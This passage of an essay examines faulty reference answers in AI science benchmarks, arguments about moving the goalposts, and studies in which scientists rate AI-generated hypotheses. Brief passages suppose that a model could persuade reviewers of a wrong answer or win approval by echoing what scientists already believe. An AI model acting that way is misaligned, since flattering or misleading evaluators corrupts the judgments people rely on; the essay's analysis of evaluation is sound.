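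Anthropic separately had experts correct 31 of CritPt's problem statements, and its Fable 5.1 model scored 88.4% on the corrected version. CritPt's makers have since released a revised dataset, CritPt v2, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists a hard subset of it among the tests in the company's main index. These benchmark questions all have known answers. When the Yale team's AI agents tried open physics problems, they did not fully solve any of them.

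### Why hard tests collect wrong answers

HLE-Physics lost 43% of its questions in the audit, compared with 13% to 26% for the three benchmarks drawn from existing exercises and exams. Hard questions are difficult to write without mistakes, but the way the makers of Humanity's Last Exam chose their questions probably also increased the number of mistakes.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributors, describes how contributors first tried each exam question on several leading models. A short-answer question could go forward only if every model failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. This filter was meant to keep hard questions, but it could also keep easy ones with wrong reference answers, because a model that answered correctly would be marked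 wrong.

Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions for a benchmark that keeps only the ones models fail, and 50 of the questions (5%) have wrong reference answers. The models solve 90% of the 950 sound questions, which leaves 95. All 50 faulty questions stay in, because a correct response doesn't match the reference answer. The finished test has 145 questions, and 34% of them have wrong reference answers.

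More generally, if a share e of the candidate questions have wrong answers and models solve a share s of the sound ones, the share of wrong answers in the finished test is

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − s)).

The better the models used as a filter, the larger the share of surviving questions that have wrong reference answers. If 5% of the original questions have wrong reference answers (e = 5%), that share is under 10% when models solve half of the sound questions, and 84% when they solve 99% of them. The formula assumes that models never match a wrong reference answer. If they matched a tenth of the wrong answers, the share in the example would fall only from 34% to 32%.

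For Humanity's Last Exam, contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got past the models. If 5% of the attempts had wrong answers and all of those got past the models, about 27% of the 13,000 would have been wrong. This estimate is rough because some attempts were probably reworked versions of the same question. Human reviewers then cut the 13,000 to a public set of 2,500, which should have caught some mistakes. But the makers did not expect reviewers to verify every solution in full, and according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question.

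The Yale audit started from questions a strong model had failed, which applied the same kind of filter a second time. This helps explain why 86 of the 98 HLE-Physics questions it reviewed were faulty, and a similar proportion is unlikely among the questions the model passed.

### Audits of other subjects

A year earlier, in July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse had found problems with the exam in other subjects. It used an AI search agent and independent specialists to check the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions against the scientific literature. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

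The exam's makers had several reviewers examine a similar set of questions and found 18% of them faulty. The figure rose to 25% when one dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as faulty, so much of the dispute is about how many experts must disagree with an answer before it is rejected. The makers also object that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search may not confirm. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers in the whole exam, but that estimate comes from a sample of 200 questions, so the true figure could easily be 10% or 20%.

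In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team from Alibaba and its Qwen AI group, reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions changed only the worked explanation, which doesn't affect a score, so they don't show that nearly half of the exam's answers were wrong.

Their results allow an estimate of how many changes mattered. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 33.4% to 43.3% on all the text-only questions, and from 14.4% to 52.5% on those whose statement or answer the team had changed. If performance on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up about 26% of the total, since a gain of 38 points on 26% of the questions raises the overall score by 10 points. The results for most of the other models in the comparison give almost the same figure. Some changes only fixed notation, so 26%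 is not quite an error rate, but it is closer to FutureHouse's estimate than to the makers' 15.4%.

Zhai and colleagues also used AI models to find suspicious answers and suggest repairs, then tested models on the result. This could favour answers that models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions. One correction shows how hard those decisions can be. In speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model, a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts each with probability min(1, P_target/P_draft), where P_target and P_draft are the probabilities the two models assign to the word. The question was what acceptance rate to expect when the same model is used as both draft and target. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because the hardware runs and rounds the two computations differently. The team changed it to exactly 1, as the theory implies,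 though an engineer debugging a real system might well prefer the original.

Automated tests of code can have the same flaws. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) audited SciCode in *SciCode-Verified*. SciCode asks models to write programs for research problems in physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology and materials science, and the best models' scores had stalled at about 60%. Four researchers examined all 65 test problems and found 263 defects, 192 of which caused correct programs to fail. One reference answer was wrong because of a sign error. Another test required such close numerical agreement that rounding alone made every correct program fail.

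Spotting 78% of the 192 errors took specialist knowledge, so proofreaders would have missed most of them. Each problem has several steps, and a model must pass every step to solve the problem, so one bad test was enough to make it fail. After the corrections, models passed 84–98% of steps, up from 45–60%, and solved 69–92% of whole problems, up from 9–27%.

Unlike the Yale reviewers on HLE-Physics, Hu and colleagues did not start from one model's failures, and they looked for tests that were too lenient as well as too strict. They found only eight that were too lenient, which makes sense because a wrong number in a test fails every correct program but hardly ever lets an incorrect one pass. Random mistakes in a benchmark therefore tend to lower scores, even when nobody has filtered the questions.

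The same four people made and checked all the corrections, so an outside check would be valuable. The highest scores also depend on expert-written background notes explaining the science behind each step, which a researcher starting a new project would not have. Without the notes, three leading models passed 80% to 83% of the steps instead of 92% to 97%.

The corrections also changed the ranking of the models. Seed 2.1 Pro solved the most problems on the original test but came sixth on the corrected one. Its original lead was only one problem out of 64, so the first ranking had meant little. Mathematics benchmarks have needed corrections too. Epoch AI corrected 135 of FrontierMath's 350 problems and removed 12 for its second version, according to Digital Applied (2026).

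### When models outperform the people who write the answers

A few wrong reference answers hardly matter when models get most questions wrong anyway. Once models make fewer mistakes than the people who wrote the answers, those errors matter a great deal and can even put a worse model ahead of a better one. Suppose a tenth of a test's reference answers are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly would then score 90%. Another model gets 96% of the questions with correct reference answers right, but gives the same wrong answers as the writers on half of the rest, perhaps because it learned from the same textbooks. It would score 91.4%, higher than the model that made no mistakes.

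Hiring better experts may not prevent this. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports in their own fields. The team hid some claims whose status it already knew among the others, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly. The team had altered four-fifths of the hidden claims to make them wrong, so rejecting every claim would have scored 80%. The specialists had evidently accepted many false claims that sounded plausible.

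The team then tried a different procedure, called audit-then-score. When an AI model disagrees with the benchmark's current answer, it has to submit evidence. An expert compares that evidence with the reasons on record and decides whether to change the answer. The model receives its score only after that decision. After four rounds with increasingly capable models, the specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. Some of that gain may have come from checking the claims again, but the result suggests that experts are much better at settling a specific dispute than at finding every error on their own.

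In both this procedure and the Yale audit of HLE-Physics, reviewers see only the cases where the model and the benchmark disagree, so nobody checks the answer when both make the same mistake. A model that knows more than the reviewer could also argue persuasively for a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues could measure their experts' accuracy because they had planted claims with known answers, but the Yale team had no equivalent.

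Auditors could reduce both problems by mixing a random sample of the answers the grader accepted with the rejected ones, and hiding from reviewers which answers came from the model and which from the benchmark. On HLE-Physics, reviewers would then have checked some of the 104 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol passed. The corrected score of 78.7% would be much more reliable if they had found few faults there, whereas many faults would have meant that the model was sometimes marked correct for matching a faulty benchmark answer.

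## Is it fair to change the criterion after AI meets it?

Correcting a wrong reference answer is easy to defend, because the answer was wrong before any AI system saw the question. It is harder to defend accepting a test and then deciding, after an AI system passes it, that the test never measured what mattered. Critics call this moving the goalposts, and the charge could apply to anyone who switches from judging AI by its test scores to judging it by whether it helps experts.

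### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described it in *Machines Who Think* as a paradox of AI research. Once researchers solve a problem, other fields absorb the solution as ordinary computing, and only the unsolved problems still count as AI.

The best-known version comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler. In his *CV*, Tesler dates it to about 1970 and gives the wording as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". People usually misquote it as a remark about the field of artificial intelligence, but he was talking about people who define humanity partly by its unique intelligence and therefore conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must not be intelligence.

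Chess is the standard example. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* concludes that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, thoroughly disproved this. Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996, though it lost the match. *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times report carried by The Spokesman-Review that month, quotes Hofstadter's reaction: "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't."

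Others in the same report disagreed about what the game had shown. Herbert Simon, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, said Deep Blue was thinking, because it could recognise useless moves and discard them. The philosopher John Searle compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, asked what "the new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested the board game go. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, and the program AlphaGo had beaten the world's best go players by 2017.

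Something similar happened to the Turing test. Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with an imitation game. In the usual version, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed in 2025, and according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, this barely made the news. In the article, a friend of the writer argues that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman.

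### The charge and the strongest reply

The charge of moving the goalposts is an argument with three premises:

1. Before any machine could pass a test, people agreed that passing it would show some wider ability, such as thought.
2. A machine has now passed.
3. Nothing relevant has changed since they agreed, except that the one who passed is a machine.

So anyone who still denies that the AI has the ability is rejecting evidence they promised to accept, and would probably reject any other evidence too.

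The accusation of changing the criterion is fair only against people who had promised to accept it. Hofstadter had tied chess to general intelligence in print, but Searle had written a book against the idea that machines can think, so he had no chess criterion to change. People who say "we keep changing the definition" often combine one group's hopes with another group's objections.

The strongest reply attacks the claim that nothing relevant has changed. It runs as follows:

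1. No short test can examine the whole of a wide ability, so testers use a proxy, a task that people tend to do well only if they have the wider ability.
2. That link comes from how people learn and think, and may not hold for a machine that does the task in another way.
3. Separate evidence shows that this machine does the task well but lacks the wider ability.

If so, the machine's pass is poor evidence of the wider ability, even though a person's pass would be good evidence. Nobody could have known this for certain until a machine passed.

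Suppose half of all candidates have the wider ability, and 80% of those pass the test. If only 5% of the candidates without the ability pass, someone who passes has a 94% chance of having it. Now suppose the same figures hold for machines, except that 60% of those without the ability pass because they can do the task by a shortcut. A machine that passes then has only a 57% chance of having the ability, up from 50% before the test.

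*Position* (2025), a paper arguing that researchers should stop giving AI human tests, supports the second premise. The makers of psychological and educational tests choose the questions and scoring by trying them on a particular human population, and a score may lose its meaning outside that population. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) make a more basic objection in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. They argue that a finite set of specific tasks cannot represent a general ability, whoever takes the test, just as no museum can contain everything in the world. They made this objection before GPT-4's high score on MMLU, so they did not invent it to explain that score away.

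Most replies succeed or fail on the third premise. Deep Blue had both good and bad critics, and two of them pointed to failures that anyone could observe. Davis observes that Deep Blue could not say whether a bishop on a black square would ever reach a white one, or even what checkmate was. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, calls it unintelligent because it was so narrow that it could not recognise a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won.

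McDermott rejects the more popular objection that Deep Blue only searched through millions of moves "blindly". He argues that any real explanation of intelligence will break it down into small steps that are not themselves intelligent, as the operations of single brain cells presumably are not. Describing how a machine works therefore doesn't show that it lacks an ability. People also know little about how they do things themselves. A grandmaster may recognise a position by comparing it with thousands of others without being aware of it.

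The good objections to Deep Blue also stop applying as AI improves. Current language models can explain checkmate and discuss poetry, so someone who dismissed Deep Blue as narrow should credit these models for their breadth or produce new evidence of something they lack. The friend in Scientific American has a point here.

Anyone who discounts a machine's high score because the test was made for people has to be equally careful with its low scores. GPT-6 Astra, for example, miscounted the bacterial colonies on a plate. The same mistake by a biology student might suggest carelessness in other work too, but in a model that excels at advanced mathematics, it may show little more than trouble with images.

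### Conditions for a fair revision

*Summits and Goalposts*, an essay on AI progress, borrows a distinction from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos between changes to a theory that lead to new predictions and changes that only protect it. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers proposed an unseen planet and calculated its position, and Johann Galle looked there and found Neptune. Defenders of an Earth-centred universe had added circles to the planets' paths, which fitted old observations but failed to predict new ones. By analogy, a changed criterion for AI is legitimate if it comes with a positive account of the ability and a new prediction, but not if it only protects the conclusion that AI isn't intelligent.

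It can take years to tell which kind of change one is looking at. Four narrower conditions are easier to check at the time:

- The reason for the change would apply to anyone who passed, human or machine.
- The earlier pass stays on record, together with what people had said it would show.
- Whoever sets the new criterion does so before anyone tests the next system.
- Humans have to meet the new criterion too.

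The proxy reply treats a machine's pass differently from a person's, but it can still meet the requirement that the reason apply to anyone, as long as the underlying rule is the same for both. Examiners would discount the result of a student who had memorised the answers, and they would not infer general brilliance from the chess of a player who could do nothing else. A critic can fairly object that passes by a certain route don't show the ability if the critic would accept the same objection against a person. Objecting only that the candidate is a machine is unfair, because that reason could not apply to a person.

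The timing matters because, as Lampa (2026) argues in *We need more science in the judgment of AI*, people who test an AI system without strict criteria will adjust their expectations to whatever it produces. Lampa criticises enthusiasts who are amazed when a model writes a game in one attempt, although its training data contains countless similar games. Sceptics can make the opposite adjustment by raising their expectations after a system succeeds.

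Hofstadter's change of mind about chess meets some of these conditions. He openly said he had been wrong, and his reason, that one can play chess without deep thinking, could also apply to a person. He then turned to music and literature, which he thought required a soul. He proposed no test for that, and few people compose or write at the level he had in mind. It was fair to give up chess as a sign of intelligence, but Hofstadter did not replace it with a criterion that a machine could definitely pass.

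The revised Turing test is a fairer change. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) accepts that language models convincingly pass the traditional forms, and proposes a harder version in which the setting, the choice of participants and the length of the conversation matter. The reason for the change applies to humans too, because a short chat is weak evidence about anyone. Every round also includes a human for comparison. The new version is fair if its organisers fix the length and choose the judges in advance, but it would be unfair if they doubled the length each time a machine passed.

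The ARC-AGI puzzles come close to meeting all four conditions. In 2019, François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills and published puzzles on which people scored near the maximum and the best models scored about 5%. OpenAI's o3 reached about 80% in late 2024, and a second version followed in early 2025. A third version, which tests exploration and planning in interactive settings, came out in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on it. *Summits and Goalposts* treats each version as a prediction made in advance, like the calculated position of Neptune. GPT-6 Astra has since nearly solved the third version. Fairness now requires people who relied on that version to say that the model can explore and plan in such settings, even if they go on to write a fourth.

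People can also change a criterion in a model's favour. The Yale team had mostly sound reasons for correcting physics benchmarks, since a wrong reference answer is wrong whichever model is tested, and it published the scores from before and after. But on four of the six benchmarks, whether a question was considered for correction depended on how one particular model had done.

A great deal of money can depend on when the criterion is chosen. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an expert panel would verify any claim by OpenAI to have built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Microsoft keeps special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI makes such a claim. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", and Scientific American asks how the panel would decide. If the panel chose its measures only after the claim, its members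 would already know which ones the system met.

### Usefulness to experts as a new criterion

The switch from judging AI by test scores to judging it by its usefulness to experts depends on three premises: test scores are a poor guide to whether an AI system will help with research, experts can recognise help, and help is what matters.

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for the claim about scores. Specialists in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics started with research projects that interested them and broke them into 43 recurring tasks, such as working out a molecule's structure from a spectrum. They assembled 1,125 questions about those tasks. Models also attempted eight whole projects. In each project, a model proposed candidates such as molecules or equations, a program evaluated them,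 and the best went into the next round.

Question scores often matched project results. Models that did well on questions about algebra and molecular properties also did well at finding equations and improving molecules. All of them did badly on questions about quantum information and the theory of solids, and on a related project most did no better than a standard search algorithm.

Two projects did not fit the pattern. In one, models looked for metal compounds whose electrons shift easily in an electric field. No model was good at questions about such compounds' properties, yet GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all found the best of 1.37 million candidates within 100 suggestions. In the other, models had to plan how to make a molecule in several steps. GPT-5 had scored 85% on questions about such planning, but its routes often contained impossible molecules or reactions. None of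 the models beat older specialised software, and the best of them was GPT-4o, an older model than GPT-5.

The result for the metal compounds is weaker than it looks. The benchmark has only 18 questions on the relevant properties, 10 on one topic and 8 on another. A model that gets 3 out of 10 right could plausibly have a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. The program that evaluated the candidates also supplied much of the knowledge that the questions tested, so a model only needed to notice which changes helped. The failure at planning is better evidence because it followed high scores on 48 questions. A model can evidently be good at single steps and still fail to combine them.

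Song and colleagues also contrast GPT-5's 86% on GPQA with the best scores of 60% to 75% on their own questions. That gap shows that their questions are harder, but not that GPQA predicts research ability poorly. Showing that would require checking whether models that do better on GPQA also do better at research. The projects came closer to such a check, but covered only a few models and one search method. They also replaced the human investigator with the model, so they measured what it could do in a computational loop, not how much it helped a scientist.

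The AI Security Institute's case against short questions rests more on reasoning than on data. Pencharz and colleagues point out that experts invent the questions, so a real user may never need the answers, and that one score for all of biology can hide a narrow field in which a model is very strong. In their long-form tasks, the model has to write a full set of instructions, for example for making a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the change spread through pollen. An LLM judge scores the plan from 0 to 10, and to get a given score, the plan must also meet the requirements for every lower score. A plan that gets at least 5 counts as feasible.

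By this measure, 86% of the plans from o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, were feasible. Specialists checked a small sample of the plans, from all the models, that the LLM judge had called feasible, and lowered the scores of more than 70%. The scoring guide required plans to name the exact piece of DNA that would carry the new gene, and many did not. The specialists applied the guide strictly rather than using their own judgement, so the lower scores don't show that the plans would have failed. Pencharz and colleagues add that it is unclear whether a model with good scores would help in a laboratory, where much of the work is finding out why an experiment failed. Long-form tasks are still only a proxy for that kind of help, though perhaps a better one than short questions.

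### Can an expert tell?

The idea of letting leading scientists judge AI is older than the language models that passed the tests. Edward Feigenbaum proposed it as an alternative to the Turing test in *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003). He had pioneered expert systems, programs that apply specialist knowledge to narrow problems, and wanted to test the quality of a machine's reasoning instead of its breadth.

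His test uses three fields, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each, a member of the US National Academy of Sciences or one of its sister academies acts as judge and questions two hidden players, a fellow member and a computer. The judge can pose problems and ask for explanations or theories, as one would with a colleague, and must then say which player is the computer. Different pairs of scientists can repeat the game. The computer succeeds if, in at least one of the three fields, the judge cannot reliably tell it from the scientist.

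This test meets most of the conditions for a fair revision. Feigenbaum described it decades in advance, a human plays in every round, and hiding the players' identities guards against judges who favour or dislike machines. But he left the number of rounds open, and with too few rounds a computer can pass even if judges can usually identify it. If each field has ten rounds, a judge has to be right at least nine times to do better than chance at the usual 5% level. Suppose the judges can spot the computer three times out of four. They would still reach nine out of ten only 24% of the time, so the computer would succeed in at least one of the three fields about 98% of the time.

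The test also measures how closely a computer resembles a human expert, rather than how much it helps one. Feigenbaum saw that an "ultraintelligent" computer would be easy to pick out because it would offer sound theories that no human had reached. It would therefore fail the test, even though scientists might find it extremely useful. Asking judges whether the computer helped them would avoid this problem, but would lose the direct comparison with a person.

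Experts also may not always be able to tell whether AI has helped them. The specialists in the DeepFact study accepted many false claims in their own fields, and a scientist who believes a false claim may feel helped by it. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) adds that "useful" and "novel" are vague terms even among researchers, who judge each other's work partly by taste and fashion. It makes an exception for the correctness of a mathematical proof, which a computer can verify, but not for whether a theorem is interesting.

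How much an AI system helps experts clearly matters to a laboratory choosing an assistant and to a government that wants to know how AI will affect research. But it does not settle whether the system is intelligent. Telescopes have helped astronomers for centuries, and nobody thinks they reason. An AI system might also show great ability and help nobody for years, if it solved a famous problem on its own in a way no expert could follow.

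It is fair to ask how useful an AI is to experts, but unfair to replace a test of ability with that question after the AI has passed the test. The reason for preferring usefulness applies to people too. Song and colleagues compare benchmark scores to straight As in coursework, which do not make someone a great researcher. But a physicist who says that GPT-6 Astra has not yet transformed her research should still acknowledge that it can solve very hard mathematics problems. She should also ask whether a new human colleague would have transformed her research in the same time.

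### The case for keeping benchmarks

Measuring usefulness properly takes far longer than running a benchmark, where anyone can put the same 1,000 questions to ten models in an afternoon. Pencharz and colleagues describe uplift studies in which people work on a task for up to several weeks, and say that evaluators cannot keep up with new models this way. Such studies are also hard to repeat, because the participants have learned from the first attempt and the AI system may have changed.

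The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts most of the criticism of benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) sums up his view as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". He gives a more basic reason to keep them in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, where he argues that rankings hold up much better than scores. Researchers found that image-recognition programs ranked in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, a much larger collection. They then built ImageNot, a deliberately messy set of web images, and trained the main programs on it from scratch. The order was the same again, even though accuracy doesn't carry over between sets of images.

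If models rank in the same order on a benchmark as they do in research, the benchmark can be useful even if it doesn't represent research accurately. A chemist could choose the model that scores highest on chemistry questions even if nobody knew what its score of 70% meant in practice. This would weaken the case for switching to judging AI by its usefulness to experts, since a laboratory choosing between two assistants mostly needs to know which is better.

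Hardt says, however, that this stability does not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks to rank language models. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses to it on a third. A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A leads. Then two weak models are added that rank below both on the first two tasks, but between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth on the third task, so its average rank becomes 2, while B's stays at 1.67. B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Models may also have trained on different amounts of material similar to the test, which Hardt compares to cramming for an exam. He suggests training all of them on the same practice material before the test.

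The project results in Song and colleagues' study are also evidence against relying on rankings in science. No model led on all eight projects. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse than its rivals on questions, but came first or second in nearly all the projects where step-by-step reasoning helped. This is the opposite of what happened with ImageNet, though with so few models it is only suggestive.

Good benchmarks are also hard to create. Lambert (2026) says in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than anyone has for creating meaningful tests of the best models. Replacing each test with a harder one also has limits. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt's group proved that when testers keep adding examples chosen to defeat the current models,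 progress can stall after a few rounds. Epoch AI suggests tasks where there is always room to improve, such as making a numerical program run faster. A model that beats the human record on such a task sets a new record, so the criterion doesn't need to change.

Koyejo argues in *Compass and certificate* that critics and defenders of benchmarks talk past each other because they have different uses in mind. A benchmark can guide developers towards better models without certifying that any of them is ready for a particular job. Hardt's evidence about rankings supports using benchmarks as guides. But a ranking can't certify that an AI system is good enough to help a chemist, since the best of ten models may still be useless to her.

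Judging AI by its usefulness has its own weakness, because people can reinterpret "useful" without anyone noticing. If the chemist tests more catalysts with an AI assistant's help and they all fail, an enthusiast can point to the extra tests, and a sceptic can reply that chemistry has gained nothing. If one of the catalysts had worked, the sceptic could have said that she deserved the credit. Companies have similar freedom when they revise the capability thresholds in their own safety policies. When a benchmark's makers change its questions or pass mark, others can compare the two versions, but they can't do the same when someone changes what "useful" means unless that person wrote down beforehand what would count.

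## Asking scientists to rate AI-generated ideas

Evaluators can settle what "useful" means before testing an AI system by defining a scale, then ask experts to score the system's outputs on it. A specialist can rate a hypothesis in a few minutes but may need months to test it. A highly rated idea may still fail, though, like the nickel catalyst that fell apart in the flask.

### How a rating study works

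Suppose a company wants to know what chemists think of its model's ideas for new catalysts. It chooses chemists who work closely enough on catalysts to notice technical faults. It writes up every idea in the same format, so that style doesn't reveal the author, and defines each rating scale in words. On a nine-point scale for novelty, 1 might mean that an idea only restates the background material, and 9 that it follows an unconventional line of reasoning. Several chemists then rate each idea independently, so the company can check how much they agree.

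Some chemists mark more harshly than others, so one person's 5 may mean the same as another's 7. Asking which of two ideas is better avoids this problem, and the Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores. It gives each idea a score s and sets the chance that an expert prefers idea i to idea j at

P(i over j) = σ(sᵢ − sⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), as in Ho and colleagues' method for comparing models.

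Say the experts compare a nickel catalyst with an iron one 40 times and choose nickel 30 times. The odds are 3 to 1, so nickel's score is ln 3, or 1.10, above iron's. They also compare iron with cobalt 30 times and choose iron 20 times, which puts iron ln 2, or 0.69, above cobalt. If cobalt's score is set to zero, iron's is 0.69 and nickel's is 1.79. The model predicts that experts would choose nickel over cobalt 86% of the time, although nobody has compared the two.

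The prediction can fail if experts use different criteria in different comparisons, such as cost in one and toxicity in another. The scores are also relative, so nickel still ranks first even if all three catalysts fall apart in air.

### Hypotheses from scientists' own papers

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists to rate hypotheses that AI models had generated from the scientists' own papers. They started with 121,640 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Of these, 68% were in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in social science and 3% in chemistry. OpenAI's o3-mini extracted the puzzle each paper addressed, its background and the authors' hypotheses. Then 26 language models proposed hypotheses from the background and puzzle alone. The team discarded any background or puzzle that came too close to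 the authors' answer.

One puzzle was why studies disagree about whether gut bacteria lengthen or shorten the lives of fruit flies. The authors hypothesized that bacteria shorten life on protein-rich diets and lengthen it on protein-poor ones. The model o4-mini suggested that bacteria shorten life by speeding up the breakdown of the gut wall. Another model, Gemma 3 12B, suggested that bacteria make no difference to lifespan once all the flies take in the same nutrients.

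The team invited 112,101 scientists, and 6,749 took part. They first had to pass a short test on the scales. For example, they had to say whether it is more probable that exercise reduces heart disease or that two litres of soda a day improve memory. Each participant received five hypotheses and rated them from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to study each one for a new paper. After removing incomplete and careless responses, the team had 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

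Only about 6% of the invited scientists took part. They resembled those who didn't in career length, publications, citations and previous work involving AI, and weighting the results to correct for who responded made little difference. But the team couldn't compare the two groups' attitudes to AI, and people with strong feelings about it may be more likely to answer an email on the subject.

The participants also knew that AI models had written the hypotheses, and the survey included a warning that some might be deliberately weak. Because the participants did not rate any human hypotheses, the study can show which AI hypotheses they preferred, but not whether they would have preferred a colleague's. Most of the models, such as GPT-4o and o3, date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

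The finding in the paper's title came from the hypotheses, not the ratings. In 0.8% of papers, the authors had proposed a "null" hypothesis, which states that an expected effect does not exist. Nearly every model proposed null hypotheses less than half as often, and in 90.6% of the cases where the authors had proposed one, no model did. Models that answer without reasoning step by step also tended to produce similar hypotheses, while reasoning models' hypotheses were about as varied as the human authors'. A scientist who rates five hypotheses one at a time would notice neither problem, because each could get a good score even if the whole collection left out an important kind of hypothesis.

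The ratings were lowest in social science for novelty, feasibility and probability. Bao and colleagues suggest, as an interpretation, that models struggle in fields with many competing theories. The differences were small, and social scientists may rate more strictly.

### Why scientists approve of an idea

To find out what made scientists willing to pursue a hypothesis, the team compared each person's ratings with that person's own average, so that lenient and harsh raters did not distort the result. Willingness, rated on a seven-point scale, rose with each extra point for probability by 0.31 points, for feasibility by 0.13 and for novelty by 0.12. Scientists would therefore, on average, be slightly more willing to pursue a hypothesis that scored two points higher than another for probability, even if it scored four points lower for novelty.

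This caution is often sensible, because a failed experiment can waste months of work. Probability mattered more in biology and medicine than in social science, perhaps because failure is more expensive there. But when scientists are cautious, an AI system could earn high ratings by proposing safe ideas that add little to a field.

Scientists were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own. A program measured resemblance on a scale where 1 means that two texts point in the same direction in a mathematical representation of their meaning. Bao and colleagues call resemblance the strongest single correlate of willingness, with a coefficient of 1.28, but that coefficient is for a full unit of resemblance, a far larger change than one point of novelty. Among hypotheses with the same ratings, a 0.1 increase in resemblance went with 0.13 points more willingness. It also went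 with higher ratings for probability and feasibility and lower ones for novelty. Including the effects of those ratings, the total is about 0.23 points.

An AI system could therefore gain approval by guessing what a scientist already believes. The preference may be justified, since the authors had usually tested their own hypotheses and might have good evidence for a similar one. But an assistant that tells them what they already know is of little help. Organisers could avoid this by also asking specialists who had not published on the puzzle, although they would know less about it.

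Senior scientists were less willing than junior ones to pursue AI hypotheses, even when both groups rated the hypotheses equally highly. Among scientists who gave the same ratings, the most cited in a field rated their willingness 0.16 points lower than the least cited. Seniority made no significant difference to the ratings for novelty, feasibility or probability. The gap in willingness was small on average, but it was about 0.51 points in social science and only 0.06 in biology. A company could therefore get higher willingness scores from social scientists by inviting more junior ones.

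Senior scientists may be unwilling to pursue an idea for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as a full research programme. Their ratings of specific qualities are therefore better evidence about the idea than their willingness to pursue it, which is better evidence about whether anyone will take it up. Together, all the factors in the analysis explained only about 40% of the variation in willingness.

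### Blind reviews, before and after the experiments

An earlier study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), did compare AI and human ideas blind. It recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Of these, 49 wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas; some did both. The ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, such as making them less biased or better at mathematics. An AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics, of which only about 200 per topic were distinct, and ranked them. A language model then rewrote all the human and AI proposals in the same style.

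Reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. This difference remained whether the team counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, 6.34 against 6.61, but that gap could be due to chance.

The humans probably did not submit their best ideas. They had ten days, 37 of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also often disagreed. When the team split each idea's reviewers into two groups, the groups agreed 56.1% of the time on which ideas belonged in the top quarter and which in the bottom, compared with 50% for guessing. The same check gave 71.9% for finished papers about language models submitted to a leading AI conference. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for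 excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10).

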